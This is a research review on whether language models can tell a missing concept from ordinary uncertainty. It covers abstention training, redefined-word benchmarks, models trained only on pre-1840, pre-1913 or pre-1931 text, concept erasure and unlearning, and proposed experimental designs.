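
*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that adapts training to what each model already knows. The researchers had a small Llama model answer every training question five times. If all five answers were wrong, they trained it to give the right answer followed by a marker meaning "I don't know". They also gave more weight to the questions it knew well. On new science questions, the model attached the marker to only 3.7% of its correct answers, compared with 44.4% for an older method. On medical questions, where it was usually wrong, the figures were 21.6% and 75.3%.

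The marker was much less informative on unfamiliar kinds of question. On the part of UnknownBench about non-existent concepts, the model used it for 67% of the questions about invented things and 50% of those about real ones. If the two kinds were equally common, only 57% of the markers would be on questions about invented things. Some of the markers on real things were justified, since a small model lacks many facts. On SelfAware, the model used the marker less often for unanswerable questions (16%) than for answerable ones (42%). It had learned to flag facts it lacked, and an unanswerable question about taste or speculation may not look like a request for a fact.

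Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that training models directly to refuse tends to produce habits that hold only in familiar settings. They first taught models to judge which of two attempts at a problem had more trustworthy reasoning, then gave them the usual training in mathematics. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score for abstention by 5.6 points over standard training, and its math results also improved. The benchmark covers unanswerable questions in general, so the gain may have little to do with unfamiliar terms.

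### What "I don't know" tells the user

A refusal is more useful if it shows which condition the user has to fix. Jung and Gonen sorted refusals into five types, which point to different conditions.

| What the model does | Condition this suggests |
|---|---|
| Says it has no information about the term | Unknown member of a known kind, or missing concept |
| Suggests that the user meant a similar term | None; it assumes a slip by the user |
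| Asks for more context | Missing input, or known word with a different concept |
| Guesses the meaning from the parts of the term | Missing concept that combines familiar ones |
| Says that the term has no date or place | None; it treats the term as known |

None of these replies clearly identifies a missing concept. The first comes closest, but a model could give the same reply about an obscure festival as easily as about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry. Most models also used the five types in similar proportions for invented and rare terms, so the form of a refusal is weak evidence of whether the term is real.

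Refusals can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23, at least some of the information was false or referred to something that does not exist. One model's response correctly flagged the "Delta Air train crash" as doubtful but then described another incident, which was made up.

The model that Liang and colleagues trained was more helpful, since it correctly explained the problem in about four-fifths of its refusals of unanswerable questions. But its training questions lacked a necessary condition or contained a false premise. One example asks for x² + y without defining y, and a model can find that gap by checking which symbols the question defines. A model could similarly point to an unfamiliar term, but it would still have to work out whether the term names something of a familiar kind that it lacks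 facts about, or a kind of thing it has no concept of.

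## What happens when the word is familiar but the meaning is not?

A signal that responds to unfamiliar wording can flag a new term, but it misses a new meaning given to a familiar word. In the contract that limits "Trademarks" to the names in its Exhibit A, the clause about reporting unauthorized use would read the same if the word had its ordinary meaning. Any score a model computes from that clause alone is therefore the same under both meanings, just as the patient records were the same in the worlds with and without the gene.

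Lawyers usually capitalize the terms that a contract defines, so the capital T would suggest to someone who knows contracts that there is a definition somewhere. But this clue helps only if the reader then looks for the definition. Systems that answer questions about long documents often give the model just a few retrieved passages, and in Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

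### More errors on old words than on invented ones

Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group to control how each term related to ordinary usage. They gave some common words new meanings, kept the usual meanings of others, and invented the remaining words. Models then answered four-option questions without seeing the definitions.

| Type of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash wrong | GPT-6 Astra wrong |
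|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The invented words did not cause the most errors, which suggests that unfamiliar wording was not the main cause. This fits Wu and Xiao's explanation that models fall back on the familiar meaning. The questions about redefined words may also be harder because the usual meaning can make a wrong option seem plausible.

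On 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a word, GPT-6 Astra used that meaning 99.8% of the time. With the statement removed, it used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time.

### Confidence that depends on the word looking new

DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 of the questions once and then ten more times with random sampling. Its first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of those (41%), all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer, and a majority vote among the samples was wrong on 142. The share of errors that repeated every time was 44% for redefined words and 30% for invented ones. Only 40 errors were on invented words, so that difference could be due to chance.

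These figures are rougher than they look. On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten samples gave the right answer. The first, wrong answer should have been the model's most probable one, so the right answer should have had a probability of at most one half. Ten right answers in a row would then happen less than once in 1,000 tries. Something besides random sampling probably differed between the two runs.

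Wu and Xiao also tested whether they could detect the model's errors from agreement among the ten samples or from its stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each on the 456 questions in the previous table.

| Type of word | Agreement among samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Common word, usual meaning | 0.60 | 0.64 |

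The model's stated confidence gave some warning of its errors on invented words but none on redefined words. The 95% intervals, 0.64 to 0.79 for invented words and 0.38 to 0.55 for redefined words, do not overlap. This result comes from one model and a modest number of errors, but it is direct evidence that confidence can help identify errors when a word is new and fail to do so when an old word has a new meaning.

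A second model would not have helped much either. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also wrong on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

Jev, the decision model that always chose an answer even when none was correct, gave more informative confidence scores once it had definitions. Without definitions, the scores predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.64 on both the made-up vocabulary and the contracts. With short explanations based on the definitions, the AUROC rose to 0.82 on the vocabulary and 0.87 on the contracts. This may be because a definition turns the problem into ordinary uncertainty among known options, which confidence scores measure better. However, the explanations also cut Jev's error rate on the made-up vocabulary from 42% to 5%, so the two AUROCs for that task are based on very different sets of errors.

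### Where the meaning has to come from

When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own explanations of the terms, its accuracy barely improved, because the explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. The source's definitions corrected 209 and made only 6 wrong. Wu and Xiao also looked at 180 questions where shared words did not point to one of the options. On these, the source's definition raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

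Definitions helped less with real contracts. On 1,500 contract questions, they raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%. They corrected 163 wrong answers but made 83 right ones wrong, and almost half of the original errors remained. Some definitions refer to other parts of the document, and one question depended on a redacted exhibit.

Some of the questions were also faulty. Models drafted most of the questions and their answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions from each source, both supported the key for 18 of the questions on the made-up vocabulary but only 13 of those on contracts. An author then reviewed 27 questions, most of them disputed, and judged 14 to be invalid or without enough support in the source. Removing those 14 barely changed the results, but most of the other keys remain unchecked. The multiple-choice format also prevented models from abstaining or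 asking for a definition, so the experiment does not show whether they would have.

The main limit of this evidence about missing concepts is that the models could understand the definitions as soon as they saw them. "The names in Exhibit A" contains nothing new to a language model. The Trademarks case is close to a missing input, because the model lacks both the list and the information that the list matters. A stricter test needs a model that has never had the concept.

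### Models whose reading stops in the past

Several groups have tried to build such models by training them from scratch on text from before a given year. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained one with 983 million parameters on 12,262 Chinese books dated to before 1840. "Fire-wheel carriage" was a mid-nineteenth-century Chinese name for the train, written with the three ordinary characters for fire, wheel and carriage. When given the words "The fire-wheel carriage is", the model continued, "so named because it has the force of fire".

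That sounds like a dictionary entry and expresses no doubt. It is partly right, since a steam engine runs on fire, but it mentions neither rails nor an engine. An earlier version of the model, whose training text accidentally included later books, continued with "what is now called a train". Liu chose this example from 14 prompts as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model responds this way.

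A question can also require a concept that a model lacks even when the model knows every word in it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…*, the model described a 2026 in which railroads cross Europe and steamships link London and New York in ten days. Missing concepts cannot fully explain this description, because ocean liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days by 1930. The model may have been repeating older predictions.

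Talkie was more cautious about whether there would be a second world war. It predicted that there would not be one, but added that "the spark may be applied at any moment". It had the concept of a world war, so it was choosing between known options. Two answers don't establish a pattern, but they illustrate how a model might hedge about a possibility it can represent and still make confident claims about the future without the concepts needed to describe it.

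A model that gives an old-fashioned definition of a word may still have learned the newer meaning. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. It defined "matches" as "the act of matching or adjusting any thing in competition" and left out the kind that lights a fire, although these were common long before 1913. It defined "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, but its definition of "train" mentioned passenger coaches, so it had learned the railway sense of "coach" and did not give it.

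### Surprisal after the cutoff

Researchers check these cutoffs with *surprisal*, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, in bits per character or per byte. When Levine and colleagues gave Talkie descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. TypewriterLM's surprisal averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Surprisal for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat across the same period.

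Liu's experiments help explain what such a rise means. They used Chinese court annals that historians compiled after 1840, covering events before and after that year. Relative to a modern model's, Lüshi-1840's surprisal was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For other modern models, the figure was about 1.00.

Liu then trained smaller models with and without later court records. Adding those records, along with some other late books, increased the training text by only 2.7% but lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models diverged from the 1820s, when the added records begin. Liu concludes that the measure reflects how much of the annals' source material a model was trained on. A new official or a new war could raise surprisal without involving any new concept.

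*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) came closer to testing concepts by comparing words. Kocur trained Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918, then put older and newer vocabulary into matching contexts. The largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode the newer vocabulary, which means it gave each byte roughly one-ninth the probability on average. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. But newer words tend to look unfamiliar, so this does not show how a model would handle a familiar word whose meaning has changed, such as "computer", which in 1930 usually meant a person who did calculations.

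A model's answers would be more useful evidence, but there is little such evidence so far. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. It includes 62 questions that a model should decline because they need information nobody had at the time. The results combine these with questions about knowledge and inference. On the combined group, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%. GPT-6 Astra knows about later events and was only role-playing, so its score is weak evidence of whether a model can recognize a real gap in its concepts.

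### Leakage from later text

A test of missing concepts also fails if the training text contains the concept, and a single passage may be enough to supply it. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his legislation. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to long-running publications. They had filtered such publications by the year the series started, so later volumes got through. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably entered the training data through a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entered the training data for one version of the model through a journal that began in 1789.

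In tests on more than 1,000 later events, TypewriterLM gave correct details beyond those in the question at most 0.6% of the time. But even its better versions did so for only about 20% of earlier events, so the low leakage rate partly reflects poor recall.

Chinese books are harder to date because the open collections do not record when they were written. Liu's first method looked for a dynasty's name in the opening lines. It assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The corrected collection still contains 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic, and none of Liu's tests on the model would have detected the remaining late material. The model that explained Bitcoin in terms of court jade was trained mainly on one of the same collections, but stray editorial notes are unlikely to have taught it about Bitcoin.

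### Can a model build the concept it lacks?

Some concepts may be missing only in a weak sense, because a model could build them from concepts it has. For example, someone in 1800 who had never seen a train could have understood a description of one as a row of carriages that a steam engine pulls along rails. If most new concepts are like this, a model seldom lacks the concepts it needs to build them and only has to combine them.

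Talkie's attempts at programming offer some support. Levine and colleagues gave it a standard set of problems in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, with a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. One problem included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understands inverse functions. Ciphers and subtraction were both familiar in 1930, so the model had to apply them in a notation it had never seen.

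But every correct program it wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example. Models trained on the modern web, which includes code, did far better. The test also counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked, so a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would be credited with solving it 63% of the time. Models trained on the same historical texts improved slowly as they got larger, so these results do not set a limit on what such models could learn.

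Talkie and DeepSeek V4 Flash both used material supplied by someone who already had the concept, Python examples for Talkie and the source's definitions for DeepSeek. Finding the right combination of concepts without help is much harder, because even 1,000 basic concepts can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. The phrase "fire-wheel carriage" narrows the choice a great deal, but it fits a carriage with burning wheels as well as a train. Such guesses can be unreliable even for common words, as DeepSeek's own explanations spoiled nearly as many answers as they corrected.

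Being able to build concepts may also make a gap harder to detect. Once a model settles on a plausible meaning for "fire-wheel carriage", the phrase no longer looks like a gap in its knowledge, even if the meaning is wrong. The unrecorded gene is a different problem, because a language model could easily form the idea of a gene that changes how fast the liver breaks down a drug, but would still need a reason to think this patient's outcome depended on one.

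## How could the distinction be measured?

To show that a model can tell a missing concept from ordinary uncertainty, an experiment has to meet four conditions:

- The researcher can prove that the model lacks the concept.
- A second set of questions is equally hard, but only because the choice among known options is difficult.
- The model makes the same share of errors in both sets.
- The researcher chooses the score before seeing the test results.

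The third condition matters because any score that detects errors will be higher on the set with more of them. Suppose a model is wrong on 80% of the missing-concept questions and 20% of the others, and a score detects errors in the same way in both sets, with an AUROC of 0.80. The score would then rank a missing-concept question above one of the others 68% of the time, even if it detected only errors and not missing concepts. If the error rates were equal, the figure would be 50%.

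The wording of the questions also has to match. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath et al., 2026) matches unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" It does not match them for difficulty, and anyone who knows that tigers are mammals can tell which question has a false premise.

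### How to make sure that a concept is absent

| Method | How certain is the absence? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave classes out of a classifier's training | High, if the network starts from scratch | Tests image labels, not ideas in text |
| Leave text out of a language model's training | Moderate, because stray passages get through | High cost, and usually a weaker model |
| Invent terms | High for the term itself | The term may only rename or combine familiar ideas |
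| Hide a variable in a synthetic task | Complete | The models and tasks are usually small and artificial |
| Remove a concept from a trained model | Low to moderate | Traces remain, and the removal can damage other knowledge |

Synthetic tasks give the researcher the most control. In the drug example, a researcher could simulate patients and their genes, delete the gene column and train a model on the rest. The researcher would know every patient's true chance of responding to the drug. But the result might not apply to a language model, which could work out that a gene might matter.

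A language model that has never read about a concept would be a more realistic subject. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing every mention of a concept is difficult. Liu searched the training text of Lüshi-1840 for the names and phrases that the filter targets and found almost nothing, but this only confirmed that the filter had run. Liu then searched for other signs of post-1840 material and found 14 dates between 1841 and 1850, and at least four whole books apparently written after 1840.

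Chat training can reintroduce ideas from after a model's cutoff if a modern model writes the sample answers. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted an answer only if every word came from a source passage written before the cutoff or from a short list of words such as "the". They also tested Talkie, whose chat training involved modern models. After that training, Talkie gave correct details about 0.9% of post-1930 events, up from 0.3%. But its recall of earlier events also rose, from 9% to 53%, so it may simply have become better at answering questions.

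Asking a modern model to pretend it is living in the past takes far fewer resources, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge.

### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model without a concept, so they may prefer to remove the concept from a finished one. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

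1. Use a sparse autoencoder to split the weights in the model's MLP sublayers into features.
2. Find the features that most strongly affect words related to the concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter.
3. In the weights that contain those features strongly, set the features to negative values.
4. Reassemble the weights and put them back into the model.

A model may still recognize a concept after losing most of its ability to answer open-ended questions about it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested several erasure methods on 18 concepts. One method, which pushes the model's internal activity toward random values when the input is about the concept, cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on open-ended questions about the concepts from 52% to 7%. Accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions fell only from 73% to 43%, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

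The researchers then trained the models on a small set of paragraphs about each erased concept. Before erasure, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Two earlier methods reduced its accuracy to 23% and 37%, but the extra training raised it to 70% and 76%. The most durable method also subtracted the concept from the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. This method reduced accuracy to 29%, and the same training raised it only to 35%.

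The paragraphs may have retaught the models some of the answers. But *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that with two erasure methods, a small model could regain an erased concept even when the new training data did not include it.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show how a network can retain a concept that its output no longer detects. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Further training silenced the output for one feature, reducing its AUROC for detecting that feature to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the AUROC to 0.815.

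In that experiment, the layer that compresses the features stayed fixed. When that layer could also change, restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear classifier's AUROC for detecting the feature in the network's internal activity also fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but more flexible classifiers still detected traces of it.

A classifier's failure to find a concept does not prove that the concept is gone. *LEACE* (2023) removes an attribute such as gender from a model's internal activity so that no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess. That guarantee does not cover other kinds of classifier. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that some linear scores may still rank cases with the attribute above cases without it, so their AUROC need not be 0.5. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore tested a newer method with several kinds of classifier.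 In predicting gender from short biographies, none beat the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender by more than 3.1 percentage points.

Erasing a concept also has side effects, and a score might detect those instead of the missing concept. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model got stuck in a loop when they asked it to suggest a romantic movie. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) shows that image and video models can reveal which concepts their developers erased. A researcher could test whether the score is detecting side effects by erasing an unrelated concept from another copy of the model. If the score rises on the same questions in both copies, it is probably responding to the side effects.

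A stricter test of whether a concept is absent would compare how quickly two models learn it, one that had the concept erased and one that never had it. If the first learns it much faster, it probably kept part of the concept. When feasible, withholding the relevant text from training is better than erasing the concept later, and *DETER* (2026) likewise describes filtering the training data as much more durable than erasing knowledge afterward.

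### A worked example

In an invented example, a model answers 500 ambiguous questions that require a close choice among known options, and 500 questions that depend on a concept it lacks. It gets 200 wrong in each set. A score chosen in advance detects these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 in the ambiguous set and 0.55 in the missing-concept set.

Each set has 200 × 300 = 60,000 pairs of one wrong answer and one right answer. The score ranks the wrong answer higher in 48,000 pairs in the ambiguous set but in only 33,000 in the missing-concept set, where chance would give 30,000. The standard errors of the two AUROCs are about 0.02 and 0.03, so random variation is very unlikely to explain the difference between them.

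Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the system refuses the answers with the highest scores. Each set's threshold is chosen so that the system also refuses 20% of the right answers. In the ambiguous set, it then catches about 127 of the 200 errors, and the error rate among the remaining answers falls from 40% to 23%. In the missing-concept set, it catches only about 51 errors, and the error rate falls to 38%. A user who relied on this score would miss most of the errors caused by the missing concept.

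An AUROC of 0.55 could also be luck if the researcher had not chosen the score beforehand. With sets of this size, the best of 20 unrelated, useless scores would typically reach about 0.55.

But a low AUROC within the missing-concept set doesn't prove the model can't detect missing concepts. The 300 right answers in that set might be lucky guesses. A perfect detector of missing concepts would then give all 500 questions the same high score, so its AUROC for finding errors among them would be 0.5. The researcher has to compare scores across the two sets to recognize such a detector.

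That comparison should use questions on which the model is about equally confident. Suppose the model's average confidence is 60% on ambiguous questions and 85% on missing-concept questions, because it mistakes the missing concept for a familiar one. Confidence alone would then separate the two sets, but a user who saw 85% could not tell whether the model lacked a concept or knew the answer. The researcher could instead compare only questions that the model answers with 70% to 80% confidence. A score that separates the two sets within that range contains information that confidence does not.

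| Detects errors in ambiguous set | Detects errors in missing-concept set | Separates the sets at equal confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Blind spot for missing concepts |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Detects errors but not their cause |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | May detect the missing concept, but not which answers are wrong |

### Testing by repair

Another way to find the cause of an error is to see what fixes it. Haußmann and colleagues match sources of uncertainty with remedies. More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, and averaging several networks reduces the variation between training runs. Misspecification calls for a larger hypothesis space or different assumptions.

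A researcher could repeat each question that a language model answered wrongly, adding one of three texts of equal length: more evidence about the known options, an explanation of the missing concept, or an explanation of an unrelated concept. If only the explanation of the missing concept fixes the error, the model probably lacked that concept. If more evidence is enough to fix it, the model was probably unsure which known option was right. The unrelated explanation shows how many answers change just because the prompt is longer.

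The explanation must not give away the answer, and the researcher must also count the questions that the model answers correctly without the explanation but incorrectly with it. Wu and Xiao used a similar design when they compared the source's definitions with the model's own explanations, but they did not include a matched set of ambiguous questions.

Xie and colleagues' results show that the wrong remedy, in this case search, can make models less likely to abstain when they should. Without a search tool, nine models abstained on an average of 27.7% of questions that lacked necessary context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" With search, they abstained on only 22.0%. When the question supplied the missing context, such as that Georgia was the country, they answered 73.8% correctly without search. These questions lack an input or a clear meaning, so the result demonstrates the method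 but does not show that the models lack a concept.

A repair can also fail because the model cannot use it. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) removed one necessary fact from each of 2,310 math problems and let models request it. Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained the fact in 87% of the problems but solved only 49%, while Gemma 4 obtained it in 81% and solved 74%. A researcher should therefore first check that the model can answer when it has everything it needs.

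### Does the model ask for the right kind of help?

A request for help can show what information a model treats as missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using problems that lacked the values of one or more variables. When asked how many values were missing from logic problems, models answered "none" only 0.6% of the time. But when two were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as too high. When models chose the missing values from a list, none picked exactly the right pair in more than 40% of these two-value problems.

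When a model's first question was about an irrelevant variable, it was more likely to ask about one of the right variables next if its reasoning had mentioned them. General remarks that something was missing made almost no difference. The logic of unawareness makes a similar distinction between knowing that one lacks some concept and knowing which one.

The models in that study included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer the latest. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found that earlier reasoning models seldom asked for information when a math problem was incomplete, and even less often when the problem was harder. When they did ask, their questions were usually accurate.

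The number of requests alone is a weak measure, since a model could ask about everything. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions differ substantially in how well they judge whether a question is needed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) scores the questions themselves, using a full and a shortened version of a software problem. A question is useful if its answer appears only in the full version, and redundant if the shortened version already answers it.

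These tests mostly concern missing inputs. In Huang and colleagues' structured tasks, the model chooses from a list of variables that it can already represent, and they leave missing rules to future work. A test for missing concepts could adapt the scoring by sorting requests into three types:

- More evidence, when the model is unsure among known options.
- The value of a familiar factor, when an input is missing.
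- An explanation, when a concept is missing.

One could ask a model that has never read about trains whether a fire-wheel carriage can climb a steep hill. It should ask what a fire-wheel carriage is. If it asked how steep the hill is instead, that would suggest it had overlooked the missing concept. The drug model could not ask for a gene test by name, but a language model in its position could ask whether anything outside the records affects how patients respond.

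Even perfect answers to an agent's questions may not make up for all missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared agents' performance on tasks with missing and ambiguous instructions. Agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. The researchers estimate that if the agents' questions were answered, they would instead succeed five points more often when the goal was missing. When the missing information was a constraint, the gap would remain at about 34 points.

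### Ruling out other explanations

Concepts that a model lacks tend to be described in rare words, so a score meant to detect missing concepts may only be detecting rare words. A fair test therefore needs both rare terms that the model knows and missing concepts described in common words.

A question's wording can also presuppose that the thing it asks about exists, as in Jung and Gonen's questions about what invented terms mean, so both sets should use the same question templates. Trained caution is another possible explanation. Measuring refusal rates on matched questions about real terms would reveal it, as would comparing the model with its base version before chat training.

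Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity may separate the two sets by topic or type of question. Testing them on new topics would help detect this. A better check is to train the classifiers on concepts withheld from the model's training text and test them on concepts erased from the model after training, because withholding and erasing have different side effects.

A crossover design would control for most of these problems. A researcher could train two otherwise identical models, withholding the concept of trains from model A and the concept of telegraphs from model B, then ask both the same questions about trains and telegraphs. Each question would be a missing-concept question for one model and an ordinary question for the other. Rarity, wording and topic would be identical across the two conditions, so a score based only on the question would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for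 telling them apart. Using both concepts would also control for one model being more cautious than the other.

Liu's smaller models shared an architecture and training method but had different cutoffs, which shows that such comparisons are practical at a small scale. The researcher would still have to choose questions that the models get wrong equally often, because a model that has read about trains will usually answer questions about them better than one that hasn't.

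### Is lacking a concept a matter of degree?

All these designs assume that a model either has a concept or lacks it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that "concept" is hard to define precisely. They settle for defining it as a group of features, examples or words that share a property people can understand and researchers can locate inside a model.

A model can also have only part of a concept. Lüshi-1840's surprisal, relative to a modern model's, rose gradually rather than jumping at the cutoff. It was 0.95 for events of the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s, which Liu describes as "a ramp, not a step". Likewise, TimeCapsule, a model trained on nineteenth-century text, had no concept of an electronic computer but interpreted the word through calculation and statistics, according to *TimeCapsule* (2026).

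The test can still work if the boundary is blurred, since a model that has read nothing about trains clearly differs from one that has read thousands of descriptions. Researchers can also measure the degree of ignorance directly by training copies of a model on 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 passages about a concept. If a score detects missing concepts, it should fall as the number of passages grows, even among questions with the same error rate and confidence.

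The objection is stronger against the idea of a *separate* signal. The score might fall similarly when the model is trained on more text about an obscure athlete whose sport it already understands. The score would then measure how much training text covered a subject, and missing concepts would be the subjects with none. The experiment therefore needs a second series of models, trained on varying numbers of passages about unknown members of known kinds.

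### Separating noise from a missing factor

None of these designs would help the original drug model if it had only the patient records, because the records would look the same whether the variation came from the gene or from noise. To tell the two apart, the model would need further outcomes, an intervention or the concept itself.

Further outcomes can come from treating the same patient repeatedly or from groups that happen to differ in the gene. Both show that something is missing, but not what it is.

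An intervention can control a factor that nobody has identified. Suppose the drug works in mice as it does in people. Researchers could breed strains in which the mice are almost genetically identical, then give every strain the drug. If responses were random, about half the mice in each strain would respond, but if the gene mattered, the rate would be 95% in some strains and 5% in others. From the second result, the researchers would learn that the missing factor was inherited, even if they had never heard of this gene.

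A person who already has the concept can help most directly. A pharmacologist could suggest recording the gene, and the new column would show whether the gene explained the outcomes. If it didn't, some other factor could still be responsible.

A benchmark that provides only a question and its answer options can test whether a model notices an unfamiliar term, but not whether it could discover the unmentioned gene. To test that, a researcher would have to let the model choose what to do next, such as collecting more records of the same kind, repeating a treatment or asking a pharmacologist. The researcher could then check whether the chosen step can distinguish a missing factor from noise.
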